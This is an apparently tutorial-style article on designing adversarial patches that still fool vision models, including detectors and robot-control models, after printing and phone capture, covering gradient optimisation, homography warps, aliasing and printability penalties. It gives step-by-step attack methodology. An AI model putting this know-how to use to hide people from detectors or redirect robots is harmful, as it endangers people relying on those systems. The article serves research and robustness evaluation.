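# Making digitally optimised adversarial patches work on paper: perspective, printing and phone-camera capture

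## What is an adversarial patch, and what changes between the screen and the photograph?

An adversarial patch is a pattern computed to make a vision model err whenever the pattern appears in the image. It occupies a limited region, such as a sticker on a tabletop or a sheet on a car roof, and can use any colours within that region. In older adversarial examples, the attacker changes every pixel of a picture by too little for people to notice. A patch is easy to see, but the attacker does not need access to the image file, because the camera photographs the patch along with the rest of the scene.

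The attacker designs the patch on a computer, and researchers test it in two ways. In a digital test, they paste the patch into an image file and run the model on that file. In a physical test, they print the patch, place it in a scene and run the model on a photograph of the scene. The success rate is usually lower in the physical test, and the difference is called the digital-to-physical gap. *TRAP* (2026), a study of patches against robot-control models, attributes the gap to printing, camera capture and lighting, and states that a patch optimised only on the computer generally loses its effect once printed.

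### Computing a patch

The calculation starts from an ordinary image x and a mask M, an array of the same size that holds 1 where the patch should sit and 0 everywhere else. The patched image is

$$x' = (1 - M)\,x + M \cdot \text{patch}$$

where both products run pixel by pixel. Where M is 0 the original pixel stays, and where M is 1 the patch replaces it completely. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, use this formula with two additions: they shift, skew and rotate the patch at random before pasting it, and they cap its area.

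Next comes the loss, a single number for how far the model's output lies from the output the attacker wants. If the aim is to make a classifier label a banana as a toaster, the loss can be the negative logarithm of the probability of "toaster". Engineers who train a network compute how a small change in each weight would alter such a loss. The attacker runs the same procedure with the weights frozen and carries it one stage further back, to the pixels. The chain rule then gives

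$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\,\text{patch}} = M \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial x'}$$

so the gradient under the mask passes to the patch unchanged, and the gradient everywhere else drops out. The attacker moves each texel (a pixel of the patch file, as distinct from a pixel of the photograph) a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, clips the values to the range a file can hold, pastes the new patch into more images and repeats. If the program rotates or shrinks the patch before pasting, the gradient runs back through that operation too, provided the operation is differentiable.

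In the formula, the model receives the exact pixel values in the patch file, but in a physical test the printer, lighting and camera change those values first. The main difficulty is that these physical steps provide no gradient for the optimisation. The attacker must either include a differentiable simulation of them in the loop or rely on the pattern to work despite the changes.

### What counts as an error, and who can cause it

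The loss depends on the type of model. An image classifier outputs a probability for each class on a fixed list, and it errs when a wrong class gets the highest probability. An object detector outputs boxes, each with a category and a confidence score (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022, *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision*). Its usual error is a missing box, though a wrong category also counts. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) therefore minimises the highest objectness score in each image. Objectness is the detector's confidence that a region contains any object.

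A segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel, so its errors are mislabelled areas. A face recogniser matches a face to an identity. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes dodging, where the system misses the true identity, from impersonation, where it reports a particular other person. A vision-language-action (VLA) model turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot actions, such as seven numbers that command an arm. A deviation in those numbers is an error, but it may not affect the task. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measures lost task success, in simulation and on real robots.

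Following the gradient requires white-box access. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, define this as full knowledge of the system, including its training data, though what matters for computing a patch is the ability to take gradients through the model. A black-box attacker cannot do this but can query the model instead. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), the attacker submits images and instructions to a robot policy and observes only the actions it returns. The alternative is to compute the patch on a substitute model and hope that it transfers. Lu and colleagues note that patches against VLA models often fit one model so closely that success drops sharply on another, a weakness their own method is meant to fix. White-box figures therefore describe a worst case for the defender and are a poor guide to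 how well an attacker who has never had the model would do.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong output, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the output the attacker chose. The same photographs can therefore yield a high untargeted success rate and a low targeted one.

The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of trials in which the patch causes the intended error, counting only trials the model gets right without the patch. This keeps the model's ordinary mistakes from counting as successes, but it does not correct for occlusion, the effect of covering part of the object. Researchers measure that effect with a control patch, an unoptimised pattern of the same size in the same place. The effect can be large. *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples* (2019) scored each printed patch by how much it reduced how often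 a model detected the target, and a plain white patch scored 0.241, a drop of about 24 percentage points.

There is more than one way to correct the ASR for people whom a plain card would also hide. Suppose a detector finds 80 people in 100 photographs. Covering them with a grey card makes it miss 20, and an adversarial patch makes it miss 60, including the same 20. The ASR is 75%, and subtracting the card's 25% leaves 50%. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) argues that the raw rate can overstate the adversarial effect and that subtraction can understate it when the card alone causes many failures. Its "conditional ASR" keeps only the images in which the model still finds the person behind the grey card, here 60, and gives the share of those that the adversarial patch breaks, which is 40 of 60, or 67%. All three rates are defensible, so a reported rate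 is hard to compare with others unless the control result is given too.

### The printed photographs of 2016

The first systematic test with a printer and a phone involved no patches. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, altered whole photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, to fool Inception v3, a classifier whose weights they had. They allowed no pixel to change by more than ε, with ε at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. Their "fast" method takes a single step, adding or subtracting ε at each pixel according to the sign of the gradient:

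$$X^{adv} = X + \epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_X J(X, y_{true})\big)$$

Here J is the loss for the correct label. Two other methods take many small steps. The basic iterative method also pushes the image away from its correct label, and the least-likely-class method pushes it towards the label the model had ranked last.

They printed clean and altered pictures together on an office printer at 600 dots per inch, then photographed the pages under normal indoor light with a handheld Nexus 5x phone pointed roughly straight at the paper. QR codes in the corners of each page let a program warp the photograph back into a flat rectangle and crop out the pictures. Each condition used 102 images. They did not adjust the attack to account for the printer or the camera.

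Their measure, the destruction rate, is the share of working adversarial images that stop working after this treatment:

$$d = \frac{\text{number with clean file right, altered file wrong, altered photo right}}{\text{number with clean file right, altered file wrong}}$$

They computed it for randomly chosen images and for a preselected set, in which the model classified every clean file correctly and every altered file wrongly, with a confidence of at least 0.8. At ε = 16 the results, counting only the model's first choice, were these:

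| Method | Accuracy on altered files (random images) | Accuracy on photos of altered prints (random images) | Accuracy on photos of clean prints (random images) | Destruction rate, random images | Destruction rate, preselected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| Basic iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Least-likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% | 87.5% |

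The least-likely-class method was the most effective attack on the screen and the least effective on paper. It left the classifier with 1% accuracy on the files, but accuracy recovered to 60% on the photographs. The crude single-step method lost almost none of its effect. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative methods rely on subtle combinations of exact pixel values, which the camera disrupts. The results from the preselected set fit that explanation, since the iterative attacks were less likely to survive being photographed when the images chosen were those on which they had worked most confidently.

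The destruction rate makes the attack look somewhat more robust than it is, because it counts a misclassified photograph as a survivor whatever caused the error. In the preselected test of the fast method, the classifier got 94.9% of the altered photographs wrong, but it also got 18.2% of the clean photographs wrong. It had classified all the original clean files correctly, so printing and photographing alone caused those errors. The QR codes also matter, because they were used to warp the photographs, which removed most of the perspective before classification. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, concludes that such prints seem to work only in limited settings, such as directly in front of the camera with small changes of light, distance and angle.

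### The universal patch of 2017

Each alteration in the 2016 experiment belonged to one photograph, so an attacker would have had to replace the scene with a print of it. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, removed that restriction by giving up on invisibility. They put no limit on how much the pattern could change the pixels under it, and they trained one pattern to work on any image:

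$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X,\; t \sim T,\; l \sim L}\big[\log \Pr(\hat{y} \mid A(p, x, l, t))\big]$$

The operator A applies a transformation t to the patch p and pastes the result onto image x at location l. The optimiser searches for the patch that makes the target class ŷ most probable on average over random images, locations, sizes and rotations. This is a form of Expectation over Transformation (EOT), the practice of optimising an average over sampled conditions. Averaging over images makes the patch universal because it cannot depend on any one background. Brown and colleagues believe that the attack works because a classifier must give a single label to a picture of several things, so a pattern more salient than any real object determines the label. They did not test this explanation separately.

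Their measured results are digital. They trained one patch jointly on five ImageNet classifiers and tested it on the same five. They trained others on a single model, and for the black-box case they trained on four models and tested on the fifth. Each point on their curves comes from 400 random images with the patch at random positions. The optimised patches did far better than the control, a photograph of a real toaster. This control is more demanding than a grey card because it also accounts for the effect of showing the model the target class.

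Brown and colleagues demonstrated their patch physically but gave no physical success rate. On a photograph of a table with a banana and a notebook, the classifier VGG16 gave "banana" 97% confidence; with the printed sticker on the table, it gave "toaster" 99%. Brown and colleagues also tried the patch on a third-party phone app, where it sometimes worked, but only when it filled a significant part of the image. They suggest this may be partly because they didn't optimise for printable colours. The printable version came with advice to keep it within 20 degrees of upright. *PatchCleanser* (2021) credits this work as the first patch attack and notes that a concurrent one, LaVAN, was only digital.

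Later research extends the universal patch to robots, and *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) tests a shared patch on five robot policies. Physical success remains uneven. For printed decals seen from almost directly above, *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) could establish only an upper bound of 0.133 on physical success.

### From the file to the prediction

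Some distortions weaken adversarial examples much more than others. When Kurakin and colleagues applied distortions separately in software, changes in brightness and contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the fast and basic iterative examples, whereas blur, noise and JPEG compression could destroy 80% to 90% of the iterative ones. Patches show a similar pattern. In *Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch*, Shao (2023) measured a digital success rate of 89.4% for an ordinary patch, which fell to 87.6% with a random colour drift of 10% and to 47.8% with a slight blur. Patches do not always tolerate colour errors, however. The success rate of a patch that Shao had confined to a narrow range of brightness fell from 74.2% to 27.3% under a 20% drift.

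A printed patch meets these distortions in the following order:

1. **Print.** The printer substitutes the nearest colours it can make for those outside its gamut, the set of colours that its ink and paper can reproduce, and spreading ink softens fine detail.
2. **Placement.** Someone fixes the sheet to a real surface, perhaps creased or curved, at a size and position that the optimiser may never have sampled.
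3. **View.** Distance determines how many photograph pixels the patch covers, and an oblique angle compresses it unevenly, a distortion that for a flat sheet takes the form of a homography, a 3 by 3 matrix.
4. **Light.** Sun, lamps and shadows shift brightness and tint, and glare can erase part of the pattern.
5. **Lens and sensor.** Imperfect focus and movement blend neighbouring texels, and the sensor adds noise.
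6. **Image signal processor (ISP).** The camera's hardware and software turn raw sensor readings into a finished picture, and *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) found that different ISPs produced different perturbations from the same adversarial raw image.
7. **Compression.** JPEG encoding discards fine variation, which may be the part of the pattern that the attack depends on.
8. **Resizing.** Software shrinks the photograph to the model's input size; at the 224 by 224 pixels that Shao used, a patch one tenth as wide as the frame arrives about 22 pixels across, however sharp the print.

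## How is the view of a flat print from an angle calculated?

Perspective is the most predictable of these distortions. For a flat print at a known position, a single homography maps each texel to its exact place in the photograph. The attacker can apply this mapping inside the optimisation loop.

### From a pinhole camera to a matrix

The usual starting point is the pinhole camera, an idealised camera in which all light passes through one point. Put that point at the origin, with the X axis running right, Y down and Z straight ahead. A point at $(X_c, Y_c, Z_c)$, in metres, then appears in the photograph at

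$$u = f\,\frac{X_c}{Z_c} + c_x, \qquad v = f\,\frac{Y_c}{Z_c} + c_y$$

Here u and v are measured in pixels from the left and top of the picture, and $(c_x, c_y)$ is the pixel on the camera's central axis, usually near the middle. The focal length in pixels, f, is the lens's focal length divided by the width of one sensor pixel. For example, the simulated drone camera in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* has a 3.43 mm lens and pixels 4.82 micrometres wide, so f is about 711. Dividing by the depth $Z_c$ makes distant objects appear smaller.

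For example, a square print 20 cm wide might be 2 m from a camera that has a focal length of 2,900 pixels and takes photographs 4,000 pixels wide. That focal length and photograph width give a field of view of about 69 degrees, typical of a phone's main camera. When the print directly faces the camera, every point on it is at a depth of 2 m, so it spans 2,900 × 0.2 / 2 = 290 pixels.

Size and distance affect that calculation only through their ratio, so a 2 m decal seen from 20 m would also span 290 pixels. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* relies on this to photograph die-cast models from close by instead of real vehicles from the air.

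When the print turns, its points no longer share one depth. Give the print its own coordinates, with X and Y measured in metres from its centre. Because it is flat, the third coordinate is zero everywhere. A rotation R and a translation t carry each point into the camera's coordinates:

$$\begin{pmatrix} X_c \\ Y_c \\ Z_c \end{pmatrix} = R \begin{pmatrix} X \\ Y \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} + t = X\,r_1 + Y\,r_2 + t$$

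The vectors $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the first two columns of R. They give the directions, relative to the camera, of the print's horizontal and vertical axes, and t is the position of its centre. The third column, which points straight out of the paper, multiplies zero and drops out. PUC-Rio's *Camera calibration by Zhang*, a set of course slides, uses the same step to reduce the general projection of a 3D scene to a map from one plane to another. Adding the camera gives

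$$\lambda \begin{pmatrix} u \\ v \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = K\,[\,r_1 \;\; r_2 \;\; t\,] \begin{pmatrix} X \\ Y \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad K = \begin{pmatrix} f & 0 & c_x \\ 0 & f & c_y \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

K describes the camera and $[r_1\; r_2\; t]$ the pose. Their product is the homography, H ~ K[r₁ r₂ t], where "~" means "equal apart from a common factor". The factor λ is the depth of the point, so dividing the top two rows by it recovers u and v. To start from texels instead of metres, the program multiplies H by one more matrix that scales and shifts the patch file to its printed size.

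Now turn the square 60 degrees about its vertical axis, with the left edge swinging towards the camera. Then $r_1$ = (0.5, 0, 0.866), $r_2$ = (0, 1, 0) and t = (0, 0, 2). Measuring u and v from the centre of the photograph, so that $c_x$ and $c_y$ vanish, gives

$$H \sim \begin{pmatrix} 1450 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2900 & 0 \\ 0.866 & 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The left edge, at X = −0.1, has depth 2 − 0.0866 = 1.913 m and lands at u = −145 / 1.913 = −75.8. The right edge, at depth 2.087 m, lands at u = 69.5, so the print is about 145 pixels wide. Its near edge is 580 / 1.913 = 303 pixels high and its far edge is 278, so the square becomes a trapezoid whose top and bottom edges are no longer parallel. The texels are also unevenly spaced, with the near half occupying 76 columns of the photograph and the far half only 69.

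If the software shrinks the photograph to a model input 640 pixels wide, every length falls to 16% of its value. The same calculation at 1 m and 4 m gives:

| Distance | Width face on, photograph | Width at 60°, photograph | Near and far edges at 60°, photograph | Width at 60°, model input | Near and far edges at 60°, model input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 580 px | 292 px | 635 and 534 px | 47 px | 102 and 85 px |
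| 2 m | 290 px | 145 px | 303 and 278 px | 23 px | 49 and 44 px |
| 4 m | 145 px | 73 px | 148 and 142 px | 12 px | 24 and 23 px |

Nearly all the lost width comes from the cosine of the angle, which is 0.5 at 60 degrees whatever the distance. The taper shrinks with distance: the near edge is 19% taller than the far one at 1 m, but only 4% taller at 4 m. At 4 m, reducing the print's width therefore describes the view almost as well as the full homography does, but the whole print covers only about 270 pixels of the model's input.

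### Eight numbers and four corners

H has nine entries, but multiplying them all by the same number changes nothing, because the factor cancels in the division. That leaves eight independent numbers, or eight degrees of freedom. Each point whose position is known both on the print and in the photograph supplies two equations:

$$u\,(h_{31}X + h_{32}Y + h_{33}) = h_{11}X + h_{12}Y + h_{13}$$

$$v\,(h_{31}X + h_{32}Y + h_{33}) = h_{21}X + h_{22}Y + h_{23}$$

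The equations are linear in the eight unknown entries of H, so four points determine all eight, provided no three lie on one line. The corners of a square meet that condition, so marking them in a photograph is enough to compute H without knowing the focal length, the distance or the angle.

Tarchoun, Alouani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks in a Multi-view Setting*, used this method to carry a patch from one camera's picture of a pedestrian into another's. They set $h_{33}$ to 1, which uses up the spare factor, and solved for the other entries from at least four pairs of points. For their own photographs they marked 18 pairs by hand between the reference view and each other view. Surplus points help because small errors in marking partly cancel. (In their matrix the entries $h_{13}$ and $h_{23}$ shift the picture and $h_{31}$ and $h_{32}$ make parallel lines converge; their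 text labels the two pairs the other way round.)

A known camera's view of a real print depends on only six numbers, three for the print's position and three for its orientation. The eight numbers reduce to six because $r_1$ and $r_2$ come from a rotation, so they must have the same length and meet at a right angle. Most sets of eight numbers break these two constraints and so describe views of a square sheet that this camera could never have.

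### Making the warp differentiable

Programs draw the warped patch by inverse mapping. For each photograph pixel inside the trapezoid, they apply the inverse of H to find the matching spot on the patch, then read the colour there. Sending each texel to its place in the photograph would leave holes where the patch expands and put several texels on the same pixel where it shrinks.

Suppose the patch file in the example has 256 texels on a side. The pixel 40 columns right of centre in the 60-degree view maps back to a point 5.65 cm right of the print's centre, or 200.35 texel widths from its left edge. That falls between the centres of the 200th and 201st columns, 85% of the way to the 201st. Bilinear sampling blends the neighbours in proportion. If a and b are the fractional distances across and down between the four nearest texels, the colour is

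$$I = (1-a)(1-b)\,p_{00} + a(1-b)\,p_{10} + (1-a)b\,p_{01} + ab\,p_{11}$$

In the example a is 0.85, so the right-hand texels carry 85% of the weight.

The derivative of I with respect to each texel is that texel's weight. When the loss gradient reaches a photograph pixel, the program divides it among the four texels in proportion to their weights, then sums each texel's shares from all the pixels that used it. For a fixed view, the weights are constant, so the warp is a linear function of the patch. The attacker doesn't need the derivative with respect to H, because the viewpoint is an input and the optimisation changes only the patch.

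### Detail that no camera would record

Bilinear sampling works well when the patch and the photograph have similar resolution. It fails when the patch shrinks a lot, and the resulting errors make the attack look stronger in digital tests.

If the program skips the full photograph and warps the patch directly into the 640-pixel model input, at 2 m and 60 degrees, neighbouring pixels map to spots about 11 columns or 5.5 rows apart on the patch. Each pixel should therefore average about 61 texels, but bilinear sampling reads only four. If one column in every eleven is white and the others are black, a pixel that lands on a white column comes out white. A camera collects light from the whole area, so it would record a dark grey with about 9% of the white's brightness.

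This is called aliasing. The optimiser can exploit it because the gradient reaches only the sampled texels. It can set those texels to whatever colours lower the loss, and the patch will then pass a digital test that uses the same sampling, even though no camera could pick out the same texels. The risk should be greatest when the warp is the same at every step. Random warps sample different texels each time, which makes the exploit unreliable but also makes the gradients noisier.

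A simple ratio gives warning of the problem. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* defines the number of texels that fall within one image pixel as

$$\rho = \frac{R\,g}{s}$$

where R is the number of texels along one side, s is the printed side in metres, and g is the length of surface that one pixel covers. The study's 2 m decal has 256 texels on a side and its camera covers 5.6 cm of roof per pixel, so ρ is 7.17. A repeating pattern needs at least two pixels per cycle to survive sampling, so the finest one that can reach the model repeats every 2ρ texels, about 14 in this case, or 11 cm on the roof.

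For the 20 cm print seen face on at 2 m, one photograph pixel covers 2 / 2,900 m, or 0.69 mm, and ρ is 0.88. The photograph thus has room for nearly all the detail in the file. In the model input a pixel covers 4.3 mm and ρ rises to 5.5. Turning the print by 60 degrees doubles the ratio across its width and leaves it almost unchanged down its height:

| Distance | ρ face on, model input | ρ across the width at 60°, model input | Finest surviving pattern across the width at 60° |
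|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 2.8 | 5.5 | repeats every 0.9 cm |
| 2 m | 5.5 | 11.0 | repeats every 1.7 cm |
| 4 m | 11.0 | 22.1 | repeats every 3.4 cm |

A low-pass filter prevents aliasing by blurring away detail too fine for the image before the program samples it. The decal study uses a Gaussian blur whose width depends on ρ. Blurring is a weighted average, so gradients can pass through it.

A round blur suits a camera looking straight down better than one at an oblique angle. The decals were optimised on views within 8 degrees of vertical, where there is hardly any squeeze. In the same study's test images, the squeeze reaches 0.34 at 70 degrees, which nearly triples ρ in one direction only. A round blur wide enough for that direction also removes detail in the other direction that the camera would have kept.

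The attacker can avoid the choice by simulating the steps in their real order, first drawing the patch at the photograph's full resolution, where ρ is below 2 in the 60-degree example, and then shrinking the whole picture. The shrinking must match the target's own software. Some resizing routines average over the whole area of each new pixel. Others read only four old pixels for each new one, which causes aliasing in the deployed system, so the simulation should include it.

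### Three ways to choose the warps

The warp can be calculated from a given viewpoint, but researchers must choose which viewpoints to use. They shift the corners at random, sample random camera poses or measure the homography for one installed camera.

Corner jitter is the easiest method to implement. The program moves each corner of the square by an independent random amount, solves for H and warps the patch. This requires no knowledge of the camera, and common image libraries include a function for it. However, the resulting shapes do not match real views well.

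If jitter can move each corner of the 290-pixel face-on square by up to 10% of the side, or 29 pixels, in each direction, one vertical edge can grow to 348 pixels while the other shrinks to 232, a ratio of 1.5. Turning the real print about its vertical axis at 2 m cannot produce a ratio above 1.11, because its edges differ in depth by at most 20 cm. The 60-degree view requires the corners to move inwards by 69 to 76 pixels, which is beyond the range of this jitter. Training therefore includes tapers too strong to occur in practice but omits the steep views that the camera will capture. Wider jitter would include the 60-degree shape, but only among a great many distorted quadrilaterals.

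The random shift, skew and rotation that Lu and colleagues apply is even more limited, because it keeps opposite edges parallel. This is a fair approximation at 4 m but a poor one at 1 m.

Pose sampling starts from the camera instead. In *Patch Attack Invariance*, Lennon, Drenkow and Burlina (2021) drew the yaw (the turn about the vertical axis), the roll (rotation within the plane of the picture) and the distance at random from chosen ranges, computed the homography for each draw, and pasted the warped patch into ImageNet photographs. Their widest ranges were 60 degrees of yaw either way, a full circle of roll, and distances from 4 to 10 in arbitrary units. Each draw gives a view that a real camera could have of a flat print, and the ranges show which angles and distances the patch was prepared for.

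Lennon and colleagues omitted pitch, the tilt about the horizontal axis, because they considered it essentially equivalent to yaw. The geometry is equivalent, but a classifier trained on upright photographs may respond differently to a pattern squeezed in height than to one squeezed in width.

Uniform sampling also produces fewer steep views than the range might suggest. When yaw is drawn evenly from −60 to 60 degrees, half of the draws fall within 30 degrees of face on, where the print keeps at least 87% of its width. The photograph behind the patch also does not turn with it. The decal study avoids this mismatch by using one simulated scene for both the patch and the background. The renderer records the exact camera position for every frame, and the program uses it to place the decal on the vehicle's roof.

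A measured homography reproduces one camera's view accurately but gives up variety in viewpoint. Some robots work under a fixed camera, and an attacker who can photograph the table through it, or obtain its calibration, can calculate the homography for that view. *TRAP* uses such a matrix to map a patch from the table plane to the image, and its threat model allows the attacker this knowledge of the particular installation. One of its printed patches is a 20 cm square, the size used in the worked example. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also renders the patch through a planar homography. It uses EOT to vary brightness and noise but keeps the viewpoint fixed.

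A measured homography reproduces the intended view well, including any effect of the print lying away from the centre of the frame, but it gives no protection if the print or camera moves. With the camera of the worked example, sliding the print 1 cm sideways at 2 m shifts it by 14.5 pixels in the photograph and 2.3 pixels in the model input. If the camera mount sags by one degree, the print shifts by 51 pixels in the photograph and 8 in the model input, about a sixth of its face-on width. In both cases the patch keeps almost the same outline but appears at a position the optimisation never sampled. A second camera on the same robot needs its own matrix. Success with a measured homography is therefore evidence about that camera in that place, but only weak evidence about a handheld phone.

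### Where the flat model fails

A homography maps one view of a scene to another if the scene is flat or if the camera only rotates between them. MIT's textbook chapter *Homographies* notes that in general no simple geometric transformation relates two views, because the mapping depends on the distance of every point.

The flat-print model soon fails when the print is curved. If the 20 cm print is wrapped round a cylinder of 10 cm radius, roughly the size of a large flowerpot, its left and right edges face 57 degrees away from a camera that sees the middle face on. Both ends look squeezed to about half their width while the centre keeps its full width, and no single homography can reproduce this. If the pot is turned by 60 degrees, one end of the print is hidden behind it.

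Cloth is harder to model than a flat print because its folds hide parts of the printed pattern and change from frame to frame, so some studies of printed clothing explicitly model how the fabric deforms.

A homography maps straight lines to straight lines, but a real camera lens can bend them, and this distortion increases towards the edges of the picture. *A Flexible New Technique for Camera Calibration* (Zhang, 1998) models radial distortion as well as the pinhole geometry. Its method recovers the camera's parameters from photographs of a flat pattern, such as a printed sheet, in at least two orientations. Neglecting distortion matters little for a small patch near the centre of the frame, but more for a large patch or one near a corner.

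Most phone cameras also have a rolling shutter, which reads the sensor row by row. Suppose the readout takes 20 milliseconds for 3,000 rows and the phone pans at 60 degrees a second. The image then slides about 3,000 pixels a second, so the 290-pixel square leans by about 6 pixels between its top and bottom rows, or 1 pixel in the model input. A homography can still describe this steady lean, but a stationary camera could not produce it, so pose sampling misses it. Vibration curves the square's edges, which no homography can reproduce.

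A differentiable renderer removes several of these limits. It is a graphics program that computes an image from a 3D model of the scene and also computes how each pixel would change if the texture changed. The same calculation handles curved surfaces, objects in front of the patch, shadows and shading. However, somebody has to build the 3D scene, and the result is only as accurate as the shapes, materials and lights in it. The printer and the camera's processing still need separate models.

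In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attacks in Embodied Vision Navigation*, Chen, Tu and colleagues (2024) used the Mitsuba 3 renderer to make patches that hide household objects from a simulated robot's detector. They placed virtual cameras on circles of several radii around each object, kept the views in which the detector found the object, and passed gradients from those views back to the patch. All the cameras were at the height of the object's centre, so the training views varied in direction and distance but not in elevation.

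On a television monitor, the detector failed in 89.26% of views with this patch, 74.38% with a patch optimised in 2D, 29.75% with a random texture and 19.01% with no patch. Because the detector also failed without an adversarial patch, these are raw failure rates and not ASRs in the sense used here.

Chen and colleagues describe 20 views for optimisation and 100 unseen ones for testing. However, all these percentages match whole-number counts out of 121 and none matches a count out of 100, which suggests that the total includes the optimisation views. The compared methods also differ in their choice of views as well as their rendering. The 15-point advantage therefore shows that the complete method beat a 2D one on a single simulated object, but not how much of the gain came from the renderer.

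## What does printing do to a patch, and how is it corrected?

Printing changes a patch's colours and softens its fine detail. A homography doesn't account for the colour change, because it only maps the patch's colours to the right pixels of the photograph. An attacker can restrict the patch to colours and shapes that print well, or measure what the printer does and include that change in the optimisation.

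### Why the print differs from the file

A screen makes colours by adding red, green and blue light, whereas a print makes them by subtraction. The ink absorbs part of the light falling on the paper, and the rest reflects. To print green, a typical printer combines cyan and yellow ink. Real inks also absorb some of the light they should let through, so the printed green is darker and duller than the screen's. Many bright, saturated screen colours therefore lie outside the printer's gamut.

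A patch optimised without limits usually contains colours that the printer cannot reproduce. The printer's software uses a profile of the device to replace them with colours on the boundary of the gamut. This can erase part of the pattern. For example, if a patch has stripes in two vivid greens and the software replaces both with the same duller green, the stripes disappear in print.

The paper also affects colours inside the gamut. It sets the brightest white the print can have, and cream-coloured stock tints everything printed on it. A matt surface scatters some room light towards the camera at every angle, which turns black into dark grey. Glossy paper gives deeper blacks, but at some angles it reflects lamps and the glare hides the pattern.

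Ink spread mainly affects tone. Most printers make intermediate shades from small dots, and ink that soaks sideways into the paper enlarges them. If a black dot meant to cover half its cell grows by a tenth in diameter, it covers about 60%, and a mid-grey prints too dark. The spread also blurs the edges between texels, though only slightly on good paper. The 20 cm print in the earlier example has texels 0.78 mm wide, so ink that spreads 0.05 mm over an edge affects about 6% of a texel. The blur matters more on absorbent cloth or with smaller texels.

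### Penalising colours that do not print

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, introduced the non-printability score (NPS) for printed spectacle frames that fooled face recognition. The score compares the patch with a list C of printable colours. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) uses a later version that averages over the patch. With the choice of the nearest colour written out, it is

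$$L_{NPS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\;\min_{c \in C}\,\big|p_{i,j} - c\big|$$

where N is the number of texels and the bars denote distance between two colours in red, green and blue.

For example, a list might contain three colours, with each channel on a scale of 0 to 1: a near-black (0.1, 0.1, 0.1), a near-white (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) and a dull red (0.7, 0.2, 0.2). The patch has two texels. One is pure red (1, 0, 0), whose nearest listed colour is the dull red, at a distance of √(0.3² + 0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.41. The other is a light grey (0.8, 0.8, 0.8), which lies 0.17 from the near-white. The score is the average of the two distances, 0.29. Moving the pure red halfway to the dull red lowers the score to 0.19.

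The attacker multiplies this score by a weight and adds it to the attack loss. An unprintable colour therefore remains in the patch if it lowers the attack loss by more than it raises the weighted penalty. Using a list can also penalise printable colours. In the example, the light grey incurs a penalty because it isn't on the list, even though a printer that can make the near-black and the near-white can make the greys between them.

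A more serious weakness, which Shrestha, Mahima and Perera note in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, is that researchers typically compute the NPS against a generic list of colours rather than one based on their printer. If that list is an evenly spaced grid over the whole RGB range, it includes pure red, which then gets a perfect score even though the printer cannot make it.

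*DOEPatch* (2023), a study of patches on clothing, took its palette from one fifth of the RGB colours. It printed a patch of 300 by 300 texels at 30 cm square on a white cotton T-shirt and compared the distribution of hues before and after printing. The paper concludes that the non-printability score (NPS) greatly reduced the colour loss. But the comparison doesn't measure saturation, brightness or the position of each colour on the shirt, so it would miss much of what a printer changes.

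The NPS can also appear to help when nothing is printed. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) tested two patches made with a 2019 method for hiding people from a detector, one with the NPS and one without. They measured average precision (AP), which reflects both how many people the detector finds and how many of its detections are false. A lower AP means a stronger attack. In a digital test, AP fell to 24.97 with the NPS and only to 44.60 without it. Printability cannot explain that gap, because the test involved no printing. Only one patch of each kind was tested, so the gap could be ordinary variation between optimisation runs, or the NPS could help the optimiser in some other way.

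### Smoothness and its cost

The NPS judges each texel alone, so it allows a pattern too fine to survive printing and photography. Total variation (TV) penalises differences between neighbours:

$$L_{TV} = \sum_{\text{texels}}\sqrt{d_{\text{right}}^2 + d_{\text{below}}^2}$$

where $d_{\text{right}}$ and $d_{\text{below}}$ are the differences between a texel and its neighbours to the right and below.

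If a patch has black and white vertical stripes one texel wide, every texel differs from its right-hand neighbour by 1, so the TV penalty is 1 per texel. Stripes eight texels wide use the same amounts of black and white but have only one such edge in every eight texels, so the penalty falls to 0.125. In the earlier worked example, at 2 m and 60 degrees, only patterns that repeat every 22 texels or more across the print's width remain in the model's input. By penalising coarse patterns less, TV moves the attack towards detail that ink spread, blur and resizing leave intact.

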